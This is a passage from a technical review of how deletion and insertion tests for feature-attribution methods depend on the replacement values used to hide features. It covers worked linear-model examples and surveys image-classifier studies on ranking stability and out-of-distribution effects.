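Under marginal resampling, a draw $X_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - X_i)$. The average drop over many draws is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean, and this is exactly the drop under mean masking. For a whole set of hidden features $H$ and visible features $S$,

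$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_H)\big] = \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \in H} w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i] + b = f(x_S, \mu_H).$$

For a linear model, copying whole training examples gives the same average output as drawing each value separately, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the features are correlated. Imputing the conditional mean likewise gives the average output of conditional resampling, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues use to compute conditional Shapley values. Because these equalities hold for averages, a tester who makes only one draw per step may still see a different ranking.

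This equality does not hold for nonlinear models, as the earlier example with $x_1^2$ showed. Even logistic regression, which converts a linear sum to a probability with an S-shaped curve, is nonlinear enough for the ranking to change. Let the log odds be $z = 3x_1 + 3.5x_2 - 2.5$ and the output $f = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The features are independent, $X_1$ is −1 or 1 equally often, and $X_2$ is 1 in a tenth of the data and 0 otherwise. For the input $(1, 1)$, the log odds are 4 and the probability is 0.98.

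- Masking $x_1$ with its mean leaves log odds of 1, a probability of 0.73. Masking $x_2$ leaves log odds of 0.85, a probability of 0.70. The method that ranks $x_2$ first wins.
- Resampling $x_1$ gives log odds of 4 half the time and −2 the other half, and the average probability is 0.55. Resampling $x_2$ gives 0.5 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise, for an average probability of 0.66. The method that ranks $x_1$ first wins.

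If the tester tracked the log odds instead of the probability, the two replacements would agree again, since the log odds are linear in the features.

### Three replacements and three rankings

A linear model with weights $w = (1, 2, 3)$ and bias $b = 0$ outputs $6 + 4 + 3 = 13$ for the input $x = (6, 2, 1)$. The features have means 4, 0 and 0. The second and third are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation 0.9. The first is independent of both.

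Three attribution methods rank the features in three different orders. Gradient times input scores them $w_ix_i = 6, 4, 3$, which gives the order 1, 2, 3. Occlusion with the mean scores them $w_i(x_i - \mu_i) = 2, 4, 3$, which gives 2, 3, 1. Saliency uses the weights 1, 2, 3 as scores, which gives 3, 2, 1.

The tester now hides the features in each order, replacing them with zero, the mean or the conditional mean. Zero and the mean are fixed, but the conditional mean depends on which features are still visible. Because $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, the best estimate of one is 0.9 times the other. The tester therefore replaces $x_2$ with 0.9 while $x_3 = 1$ is visible, and $x_3$ with 1.8 while $x_2 = 2$ is visible. Once both are hidden, their estimates are 0. The estimate of $x_1$ is always 4.

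With conditional means, saliency's order starts by hiding $x_3$, which *raises* the output from 13 to $6 + 4 + 3 \times 1.8 = 15.4$, because the high value of $x_2$ makes the imputed $x_3$ higher than the actual one. Hiding $x_2$ as well lowers the output to $6 + 0 + 0 = 6$, and hiding $x_1$ lowers it to 4. These three outputs sum to 25.4. The table gives the outputs after one, two and three removals for every combination.

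| Replacement in the test | Gradient times input (1, 2, 3) | Occlusion with the mean (2, 3, 1) | Saliency (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7, 3, 0; sum **10** | 9, 6, 0; sum 15 | 10, 6, 0; sum 16 |
| Mean | 11, 7, 4; sum 22 | 9, 6, 4; sum **19** | 10, 6, 4; sum 20 |
| Conditional mean | 11, 8.8, 4; sum 23.8 | 10.8, 6, 4; sum **20.8** | 15.4, 6, 4; sum 25.4 |

Lower sums are better. Adding the original output of 13 to each sum and dividing by four gives the deletion score and doesn't change the ranking. Gradient times input ranks first when features are replaced with zero, last when they are replaced with the mean, and second when they are replaced with conditional means. The rank correlation between the zero and mean rankings is −0.5.

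All three methods are correct about the model. A gradient and a comparison with a reference value can rank features differently even when the model is linear. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The second investment has the larger gradient, but if the person puts 1,000 dollars into the first and 50 dollars into the second, the first contributes 1,050 dollars and the second only 500.

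### Added noise and a sign error

*Back to the Baseline* states two propositions about linear models. The first is that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score when the tester replaces features with zero. This is correct if the methods also use zero. The first three then assign $w_ix_i$ to each feature. RISE assigns $b + \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x + w_ix_i)$, which gives the same order because the other terms are the same for every feature. With zero replacement, $\delta_i = w_ix_i$, so this order is the best possible.

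The second proposition concerns a tester who *adds* random noise to a feature, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and keeps the original value underneath. It states that saliency and SmoothGrad, which both assign $w_i$ in a linear model, are then optimal. That is wrong, because the direction is reversed. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature $i$ changes the output on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i(x_i + \xi) - w_ix_i\big] = w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\xi] = \tfrac{1}{2}w_i.$$

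Adding noise to features with positive weights raises the output. To keep the area under the curve small, the tester must therefore perturb features in ascending order of weight. Saliency and SmoothGrad rank them in descending order and get the worst possible score. The proof for zero replacement omits a minus sign but still reaches the right order. The proof for added noise uses the same direction, which is wrong because the sign there is plus. The paper extends both results to the insertion score, where the added-noise result needs the same correction.

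The paper's main point still holds, because the best order depends on $w_ix_i$ with zero replacement and on $w_i$ alone, in ascending order, with added noise. For the weights $(1, 2, 3)$ and the input $(1, 1, 1)$, gradient times input and saliency both rank the features 3, 2, 1. This is the best of the six possible orders with zero replacement and the worst with added noise. The best order can also happen to be the same for both replacements. With the same weights and the input $(6, 2, 1)$, it is 1, 2, 3 in both cases.

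The result also depends on the paper's definition of saliency as the signed gradient, whereas saliency normally ignores the sign. If all the weights were negative, ranking by absolute value would put them in ascending order, and saliency would be optimal after all. If the noise replaced the feature's value, as in the paper's image experiments, the average drop would be $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which matches neither group of methods.

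Noise does favour saliency when the test scores the absolute change in output. Suppose that the tester adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to a set $T$ of features. The average signed change is zero, so all orders tie on the usual deletion score. The average absolute change is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_{i \in T} w_i\xi_i\Big| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in T} w_i^2},$$

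which is largest when $T$ contains the features with the largest absolute weights.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) used this kind of scoring. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and explained 100 of its predictions. They then perturbed the features that each method rated least important, so a smaller change in output was better. With zero replacement, the best methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best with added noise. The pattern was the same when they perturbed the most important features, and on a second dataset, about home loans.

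Han and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy of explanations, which here are simple models, usually linear, that imitate the original model around one input. Even if an explanation is accurate for one set of perturbations, there is another set for which its error is at least as large as the distance between the original model and the closest simple one. For a linear model that distance is zero, so the theorem imposes no limit. The weights predict the effect of every perturbation perfectly, and information is lost only when a method reduces them to one ranking.

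### Beyond linear models

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends the analysis to additive functions, $f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, in which each feature can have its own curve. Replacing feature $j$ with a fixed value $r_j$ lowers the output by $f_j(x_j) - f_j(r_j)$, which still doesn't depend on the other features. Sorting features by this drop gives the best score. The drop equals the feature's Shapley value for the same replacement values, so ranking by Shapley values is optimal.

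The result also holds for any strictly increasing function of an additive one, such as logistic regression. Swapping two neighbouring features in the order changes only one altered input, and an increasing function preserves which version of that input has the lower output. If the function is also differentiable, integrated gradients finds the best order too. Both results require one fixed set of replacement values, because averaging probabilities over several sets can change the best order, as in the logistic regression example above.

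Hama and colleagues tested six attribution methods on a neural network that predicts the mass of an electron pair from 16 measurements of a particle collision. They scored each method by the area between its insertion curve and a straight line joining the curve's ends. Higher is better, and inserting features in random order scores zero on average if the model is additive. When the reference was another real collision, gradient times input scored 7.6 and ranked fifth. When the reference was the average of every feature, it scored 21.6 and ranked second, almost level with integrated gradients and one other method. Kernel SHAP ranked first with both references.

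The linear formula suggests a reason for the jump. Hama and colleagues had standardized the features, so their means were zero. Gradient times input implicitly compares each feature with zero, which was then also the test's replacement value. However, the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the methods that need a reference, such as integrated gradients, also received a new one.

Interactions break these guarantees. Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Let $\Delta_u$ be the part of the change in output that appears only when all the features in the set $u$ have changed, and let $\lceil u \rceil$ be the step at which the last of them changes. Hama and colleagues prove that the sum of all $n + 1$ outputs along the curve, for $n$ features, is

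$$\sum_{u} (n - \lceil u \rceil + 1)\,\Delta_u.$$

Single features get the same weights as in the linear case. But an interaction counts only from the step at which its last feature changes, while Shapley values divide it equally among its features.

They give an example with three features in which this difference matters. One version of it is $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 1.5x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$ with zero replacement. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Revealing the features in that order produces the outputs 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. Revealing $x_3$ before $x_2$ produces 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5. The Shapley order scores worse on insertion because $x_2$ adds only 0.5 once $x_1$ is visible. It scores better on deletion, with outputs of 3, 1 and 0 against 3, 2 and 0, so the two scores no longer agree on which order is better, even with the same replacement.

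A replacement can create an interaction that the model does not have. In the worked example with conditional means, hiding $x_3$ raises the output by 2.4 if $x_2$ is visible but lowers it by 4.8 if $x_2$ is already hidden. The conditional Shapley values are 2, 5.8 and 1.2, so they rank $x_2$ first, then $x_1$, then $x_3$. This order gets a sum of 23.6 in the conditional deletion test, which is worse than the 20.8 for occlusion with the mean, even though the Shapley values used the same replacement as the test. The same order has the best conditional insertion score of all six orders.

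When features interact, there may be no ranking that is best at every step. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that one ranking can be best for every number of visible features if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below. Linear models with fixed replacement values meet this condition, since adding the feature with the next-largest drop always gives the best set of the next size. The condition fails for $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with zero replacement, where the best single feature to reveal is $x_1$ but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$. No heatmap for this prediction can give a ranking that is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues consider the condition unrealistic for many real models, and point out that anyone who presents a single heatmap implicitly assumes it.

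## How far do rankings move on image classifiers?

For a linear model, a formula based on the weights gives the best order of features for any given replacement. Deep image classifiers have no such formula, so researchers run the hiding test on the same attribution methods several times, changing the replacement each time, and compare the rankings.

### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher and colleagues ran such an experiment on 100 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared five attribution methods: LRP, integrated gradients, gradient times input, saliency, and saliency averaged over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad. They also included a random ordering, to see how well an uninformative heatmap does. Three parts of the test varied:

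- The replacement was one of the five introduced earlier: the dataset mean, training patches, a single colour, a fill from surrounding pixels or a diffusion model.
- The number of patches per image was 25, 100, 500 or 5,000. Each patch received the average score of its pixels.
- The classifier was one of two ResNet50 networks, which have the same architecture but went through different training procedures.

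All combinations make 40 setups, which produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant patches were hidden first and 23 when the least relevant were hidden first. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could pick the setup in which it does best.

The top-ranked method also changed, as in the earlier example with integrated gradients, LRP and saliency. A count of rankings doesn't show this, because it treats a swap between two nearly tied methods at the bottom the same as a new winner. The table adds the rankings themselves, from best to worst, when the least relevant patches are hidden first.

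| Replacement | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from random training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two of these tests and last in the other two, where LRP ranks first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also reports reversals between the two removal orders among variants of integrated gradients, although that experiment retrained the network.

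The replacement was only partly responsible for the 17 and 23 rankings. Blücher and colleagues scored each setup by how closely its ranking matched the most common one, with heavier penalties for differences near the top. They then correlated this score with each part of the setup:

| Part of the setup | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 0.57 | 0.53 |
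| Replacement | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |

These figures overstate the effect of the replacement. Replacements have no natural order, unlike patch counts, so Blücher and colleagues tried every ordering of the five and reported the highest correlation. This procedure would usually produce some correlation even if the replacement had no effect on the ranking. The number of patches therefore mattered at least as much as the replacement. The correlations also do not show how many of the 17 rankings would remain if a tester fixed the network and the number of patches and varied only the replacement.

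### Measuring how much a replacement destroys

To bring some order to the 40 setups, Blücher and colleagues hid patches in random order and recorded the probability of the class that the network had originally predicted. The average of this probability over the whole curve is their reliability measure, which they call the R-OMS score (for "reference-out-of-model-scope"). If $\pi_k$ contains the first $k$ patches of a random order $\pi$, the score is

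$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f\big(\tilde{x}(N \setminus \pi_k)\big)\right].$$

$R$ is the deletion score of a random heatmap. If $R$ is high, the network still predicts the original class with many patches missing, but if it is low, the prediction collapses almost regardless of which patches the tester hides.

The diffusion model consistently scored highest. Patches from random training images scored low and made the network's confidence fall steeply. Each pasted patch is a piece of a real photograph, but it conflicts with the rest of the image, and the network can no longer use the original content that remains.

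Increasing the number of patches raised the score for some replacements and lowered it for others. The mean, the single colour and the training patches were less destructive when the image had a few large patches. The fill from surrounding pixels and the diffusion model were less destructive when it had many small ones, because a small gap is easier to fill plausibly. Changing the patch size therefore also changes how destructive the replacement is, which may explain why the number of patches affected the rankings so much. The choice of replacement still had the largest effect on $R$, ahead of the number of patches and the network, and patch shape had the smallest.

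Blücher and colleagues then sorted the 40 setups by $R$. At high $R$, the most-relevant-first rankings agreed fully. The least-relevant-first rankings were most consistent at medium $R$, although their top-ranked methods agreed at low $R$. At low $R$, the random ordering outperformed established attribution methods in both tests. Blücher and colleagues take this as confirmation that such setups are unreliable.

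$R$ correlated with closeness to the most common ranking at 0.79 for most relevant first and 0.45 for least relevant first. For most relevant first, $R$ did clearly better than the number of patches or the replacement alone. A variant of $R$ that doesn't refer back to the original image had correlations of 0.59 and 0.11. Sorting the setups randomly gave correlations with a standard deviation of 0.16.

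All of these figures measure agreement, so they don't show that the most common ranking is correct. Which ranking is most common also depends on which setups the experimenters included.

### Why the two removal orders work at opposite ends

One removal order can distinguish two methods when the other order cannot. For example, in an image with four patches, patches 1 and 2 show a dog, and patches 3 and 4 show a lawn. Method A ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, and method B ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, so B wrongly ranks a lawn patch above a dog patch.

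With a harsh replacement, the classifier outputs 1 for "dog" if both dog patches are visible and 0 otherwise. With a gentle replacement, one visible dog patch is enough. The areas under the curves are:

| Replacement | $R$ | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.33 | A 0.2, B 0.2 | A 0.6, B 0.4 |
| Gentle | 0.67 | A 0.4, B 0.6 | A 0.8, B 0.8 |

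With the harsh replacement, hiding patch 1 destroys the prediction, so the choice of second patch doesn't affect the deletion test. With the gentle replacement, patch 1 alone preserves the prediction. Both methods hide patch 1 last in the least-relevant-first test, so they tie there.

The same effect limits how far any method can get from a random ordering. Let $D$ be a method's area with the most relevant patches hidden first, and $L$ its area with the least relevant hidden first. Blücher and colleagues define a gain over the random ordering for each:

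$$G_D = R - D \le R, \qquad G_L = L - R \le 1 - R.$$

The limits arise because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If $R$ is 0.1, even a perfect method can improve on random by at most 0.1 in the deletion test (most relevant first), but by up to 0.9 in the reverse test (least relevant first). As expected, the average distance between the methods' curves in the experiment correlated with $R$ at 0.88 in the deletion test and −0.92 in the reverse test.

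This also explains the reversals among integrated gradients, LRP and saliency. Training patches give a low $R$, so the least-relevant-first test should separate the methods better, and it ranks LRP first and integrated gradients last. The diffusion model gives a high $R$, so the most-relevant-first test should separate them better, and it produces the same order. Integrated gradients ranks first only in the other two combinations, where the methods should be harder to separate.

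In the deletion test, a high $R$ therefore makes the altered images more reliable and the methods easier to tell apart. In the reverse test, these two goals conflict because the replacements that confuse the network most also separate the methods best, which is why medium values of $R$ gave the most consistent rankings.

### The symmetric relevance gain

Since one removal order tends to work where the other fails, Blücher and colleagues add the two gains:

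$$G = G_D + G_L = (R - D) + (L - R) = L - D.$$

They call $G$, the area between a method's two curves, the symmetric relevance gain. $R$ drops out of $G$, and a random ordering scores zero. In the dog example, method A scores 0.4 and method B scores 0.2 with either replacement, even though the separate areas all differ between the replacements.

On the real images, the symmetric gain reduced the number of different rankings to 7. These rankings differed in the order of neighbouring methods and of methods low in the ranking, while the rankings from each removal order alone had disagreed about the top methods.

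Adding the two gains together also made the scores themselves steadier. Across the 40 setups, the variance of LRP's gain was 0.0110 with the most relevant features first, 0.0128 with the least relevant first and 0.0005 for the sum. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so a setup that increased one reduced the other by almost the same amount.

The table below shows the symmetric gains on the standard ResNet50 with 25 patches and a fill computed from surrounding pixels. The last column shows the gain in the deletion test alone with a fill from the diffusion model.

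| Method | Symmetric gain, fill from surrounding pixels | Deletion gain, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Saliency averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The five methods rank in the same order in both columns. Blücher and colleagues conclude that testers can use the symmetric gain with a fill that needs little computation instead of a diffusion model. Shapley values scored 0.40 or more, depending partly on whether they used the same fill as the test, but they take far more computation.

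Some results depended on how the experimenters processed the scores. In the symmetric test, taking absolute values raised the gain of gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19, a larger change than the gap between LRP and saliency. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies lowered that method's gain from 0.23 to 0.12.

The cancellation of $R$ does not make the symmetric gain independent of the replacement, because $L$ and $D$ still depend on it. In a linear model with fixed replacement values $r$, $L + D$ always equals $f(x) + f(r)$, so the symmetric gain is

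$$G = L - D = f(x) + f(r) - 2D.$$

For a given replacement, only $D$ differs between methods, so the symmetric gain ranks them exactly as the deletion score does. The linear model with the weights $(1, 2, 3)$, which earlier produced opposing rankings, shows the consequence:

| Replacement | Gradient times input | Occlusion with the mean | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | **1.5** | −1 | −1.5 |
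| Mean | −0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |

Gradient times input still falls from first place to last. The symmetric gain can compensate for a replacement that damages the prediction too much or too little overall, but not for zero and the mean changing different features by different amounts.

### Eleven other replacements

*Back to the Baseline* tested a wider range of attribution methods and a different set of replacements. For the deletion test, it ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet50. The 11 replacements fall into these groups:

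- one colour for every hidden pixel: zero, the dataset mean, the dataset median, the image's own average, or a random colour
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- a version of the image in which the strengths or the positions of its spatial frequencies (the fine and coarse wave patterns that make up a picture) have been scrambled.

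On ResNet50, deletion rankings varied widely with the replacement, while insertion rankings were more stable. The experiment also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with 9 replacements and 6,000 explanations. Deletion rankings were as unstable on the transformer as on ResNet50, and insertion rankings depended on the replacement more than they did on ResNet50.

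*Back to the Baseline* attributes the stability of insertion rankings to methods that quickly restore something the network can recognize, whatever replacement fills the starting image. On this account, the insertion score mostly reflects how the network handles strange images. Stable rankings therefore do not necessarily make insertion the better test.

*Back to the Baseline* then applied the symmetric relevance gain to 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50. It reports that the rankings were as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. It shows the rankings in charts without counting the distinct orders, so they can't be compared directly with Blücher and colleagues' reduction from 17 and 23 rankings to 7. But the instability contradicts the broader claim that the symmetric gain makes the choice of replacement unimportant.

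*Back to the Baseline* offers the explanation that Blücher and colleagues tested only replacements that leave much of the image's information in place. That is plausible for the diffusion model and the fill from surrounding pixels, but less so for the patches from random training images, which steeply reduced the original class's probability. However, Blücher and colleagues track that probability, whereas *Back to the Baseline* tracks how far the network's raw outputs fall. A patch that shows a different object can lower the original class's probability while keeping the raw outputs for other classes high.

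Other differences between the papers could also matter. *Back to the Baseline* compared more methods, which leaves more room for rankings to change. It also defines its deletion score with the raw class output, or logit, which has no fixed limits, so the bounds $R$ and $1 - R$ for probabilities don't apply. The linear example suggests another possible cause, since black, the mean colour and noise alter different pixels by different amounts. Neither study ran an experiment to separate these explanations.

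The two sets of replacements overlap only slightly, in the dataset mean and some form of random plain colour. The 11 replacements in *Back to the Baseline* include no learned conditional fill, and Blücher and colleagues did not test noise, shuffled pixels or scrambled frequencies. The reduction to 7 rankings is good evidence for the symmetric gain within their five replacements, but there is little reason to expect the same stability with noise or scrambled images.

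### Single pixels or whole patches

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues varied the replacement in two kinds of deletion test, one ranking individual pixels and the other ranking patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Using a ResNet-50 and 2,000 ImageNet images, they tested nine attribution methods and three maps that explain nothing about the network: random values, an edge filter, and a smooth bright spot in the centre of the image.

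They compared black, white and two kinds of random values, and measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, $\tau$ is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the share of pairs that switch is $(1 - \tau)/2$.

For individual pixels, $\tau$ was sometimes below 0.2, so more than 40% of the pairs switched order when the replacement changed. For patches, it was always above 0.85, so fewer than 7.5% did. Both tests used the same network, images and heatmaps, and a similar number of steps (224 for pixels and 256 for patches). The pixel test may have been less stable because hiding scattered pixels covers a picture with fine speckles, whose appearance depends heavily on the replacement.

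The patch test was stable across replacements but still not trustworthy. On the ResNet-50, both the patch test and the pixel test ranked the random map well. No faithfulness test in the study ranked all three uninformative maps near the bottom for every network and dataset. Stassin and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods tend to outperform the rest because their heatmaps pick out sparse, scattered pixels. They suggest comparing methods with similar maps, for example gradient-based methods only with each other.

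### When high correlations say little about the winner

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They replaced pixels with the dataset mean, a blurred copy of the image or uniform noise, and found that the resulting scores were largely redundant. Their experiments covered 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. On ImageNet, which they tested with a ResNet-18, the rank correlations between replacements were:

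| Test | Mean and blur | Mean and noise | Blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, least relevant first | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

They hid at most 15% of the pixels to keep the altered images close to the originals. The insertion tests likewise revealed only a small part of each image, so replacement pixels made up most of what the network saw. This probably explains why switching to noise affected insertion more than deletion.

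These correlations don't show whether the same attribution method ranks best with both replacements. Gevaert and colleagues computed the correlation between two sets of scores for each method and averaged it over the methods, so a high value means that a method does well on the same images with both replacements. Suppose switching from the mean to noise raises one method's deletion score by 0.1 on every image and leaves a competitor's scores unchanged. Both methods then have a correlation of 1, but the competitor may move from second place to first. Images that the network recognizes confidently also start with higher outputs, which could produce similar scores with any replacement.

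They also found that, with a fixed replacement, most tests ranked the attribution methods quite differently from one image to the next. An average over 100 images can therefore put two methods with similar scores in the wrong order by chance, so some of the 17 and 23 rankings that Blücher and colleagues counted may be due to sampling.

### Replacements that only look neutral

Noise changes every time a tester repeats the experiment. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, criticized an earlier comparison of mean and noise replacement for this reason. They used five reproducible replacements on a ResNet-50: black, grey, white, the colour that becomes zero after the network's preprocessing, and a blurred copy of the image. In the hiding tests, they replaced one pixel at a time until the whole image was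 replaced. They found that these supposedly neutral images still influenced the evaluation of heatmaps, and concluded that the tests lack robustness.

Blur can mean several different replacements, depending on its strength. Previous work had used a blur with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 pixels, which can leave the original class with a probability far above zero. Brunke and colleagues used 10 pixels, which reduces that probability to about zero. They also report that their measurements do not support Petsiuk and colleagues' choice of a constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion.

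Some of the variation in rankings comes from how the heatmaps are computed. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 images, using independent sets of 32,768 random masks, about four times the usual number. The three maps matched closely for only 389 images. Even with enough masks, the result could depend on what RISE used to replace masked pixels. In one photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one replacement and the feet with another. The ranking in a comparison that includes RISE can therefore change with the masks or RISE's own replacement, even if the replacement used in the test stays the same.

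### One replacement, several, or an average

Gevaert and colleagues recommend choosing the one replacement that makes most sense for the dataset and the model, because they consider the others redundant. Stassin and colleagues instead recommend testing with several. The second recommendation is better supported, because Stassin and colleagues compared the order of the methods directly and found that it changed substantially in the pixel test.

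Papers also differ in which replacements they use. In 2026, Møller and colleagues used the same two replacements as Petsiuk and colleagues. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method for vision transformers, averages every score over black, mean and blur replacements.

Averaging scores over several replacements prevents an experimenter from choosing only the most favourable result, but it can hide a change in which method ranks first. The experimenter also still chooses which replacements to average. For a linear model, the average deletion score over several fixed replacements equals the score for a single replacement whose values are their average. Adding white to a set of black, mean and blur can therefore change the winner, just as switching from one replacement to another can. Reporting the ranking separately for each replacement would show whether the top place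 changes or only the lower ones.

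## Is the disagreement caused by inputs the model has never seen?

Ordinary image classifiers are not trained on photographs covered in black squares, so their output for these out-of-distribution inputs may be unreliable. If covering pixels lowers the output, the classifier may have lost pixels it relied on, or it may be reacting to the squares. Replacements for hidden pixels differ in how strange they make an image look, which could explain why they produce different rankings of attribution methods.

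### Two parts of a drop in output

As before, $\tilde{x}(S)$ is the input in which only the features in $S$ keep their values. The drop that a tester records has two parts:

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}(S)) = \Big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]\Big) + \Big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S] - f(\tilde{x}(S))\Big).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$ is the model's average output over all plausible completions of the visible features. The first bracket measures the effect of losing information, which is the same for every replacement. The second measures the effect of the particular replacement, which can distort the test if it gives the model an unfamiliar input.

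Unfamiliar inputs change a ranking only if they affect some attribution methods' scores more than others. If the unfamiliar look of black squares lowers every output by 0.2, the order stays the same. But suppose method A's top pixels form one block, while method B's are scattered. Hiding A's pixels lowers the output by 0.6, with 0.5 due to lost information and 0.1 due to the unfamiliar black block. Hiding B's pixels lowers it by 0.7, with 0.3 due to lost information and 0.4 due to the unfamiliar black speckles. B therefore ranks higher, even though A found the more important pixels.

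In a linear model, however, the second bracket changes with the replacement values and not only with how unfamiliar the inputs are, which is why rankings could reverse there without any erratic outputs.

### Mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how hiding patches of an image changes classifiers' predictions. When they blacked out a random half of each image, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, an effect they call missingness bias. For a photograph of a flatworm, the network predicted crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A grid of black squares resembles a crossword, so the network was using the black patches as evidence.

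The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues hid the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original class. Filling the patches with the dataset mean or random colours had much the same effect as black. Blurring caused less bias, but the objects in fully blurred images were still roughly recognizable.

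A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it cannot skip a region. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so the tester can delete the tokens of the hidden patches without replacing them.

When tokens were deleted, a small vision transformer still predicted all classes about equally often. It usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related one, such as sea slug for the flatworm. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast in images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking but a transformer still classifies correctly. Deleting tokens explains only part of the difference, since the transformer was also much less biased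 than the ResNet-50 when both received black patches.

Partial sets of tokens are also new to a transformer trained on complete images. Jain and colleagues therefore retrained both networks with a random half of the patches hidden. The retrained ResNet-50 behaved very differently from the original, while the transformer's behavior hardly changed, so partial sets had apparently not disrupted the original transformer.

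They then ran a hiding test on four sets of LIME explanations: the network's own, those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random ones. On the standard ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so a ranking from such a test would depend on small, possibly accidental differences. On the transformer, its own explanations had the most effect, followed by those of the transformer trained from a different start, while the ResNet-50's explanations and the random ones had little effect. After retraining, the test could also distinguish the explanations on the ResNet-50. The experiment used only one attribution method, so it doesn't show how several methods would rank under different replacements.

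### Where the score comes from

*Back to the Baseline* measures strangeness at every step of a test. It compares the altered image with the training images, using the network's internal features $h$ instead of the pixels:

$$\text{strangeness}(\tilde{x}) = \min_i \lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h(x_i) \rVert,$$

where the $x_i$ are training images. The score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so it is large if no training image produces similar features.

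By this measure, about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score comes from in-distribution ones. The insertion figure supports *Back to the Baseline*'s explanation for its stable insertion rankings. The paper concludes from the deletion figure that deletion could be reliable with a good replacement for the deleted pixels.

The deletion figure is less reassuring than it seems, because most of the area under a deletion curve comes from the first few steps, where the output is still high for every method. Suppose two methods produce the outputs 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1. The first two outputs make up 83% and 90% of the respective totals, but the methods differ only at the third step. The ranking can therefore depend entirely on unfamiliar images even when most of the score comes from familiar ones.

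*Back to the Baseline* also compares replacements by how much information they remove, measured by the fall in the network's raw outputs. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Some were not neutral even on their own, since a ResNet50 given images made up entirely of one replacement confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements tested.

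### An image that looks empty to the network

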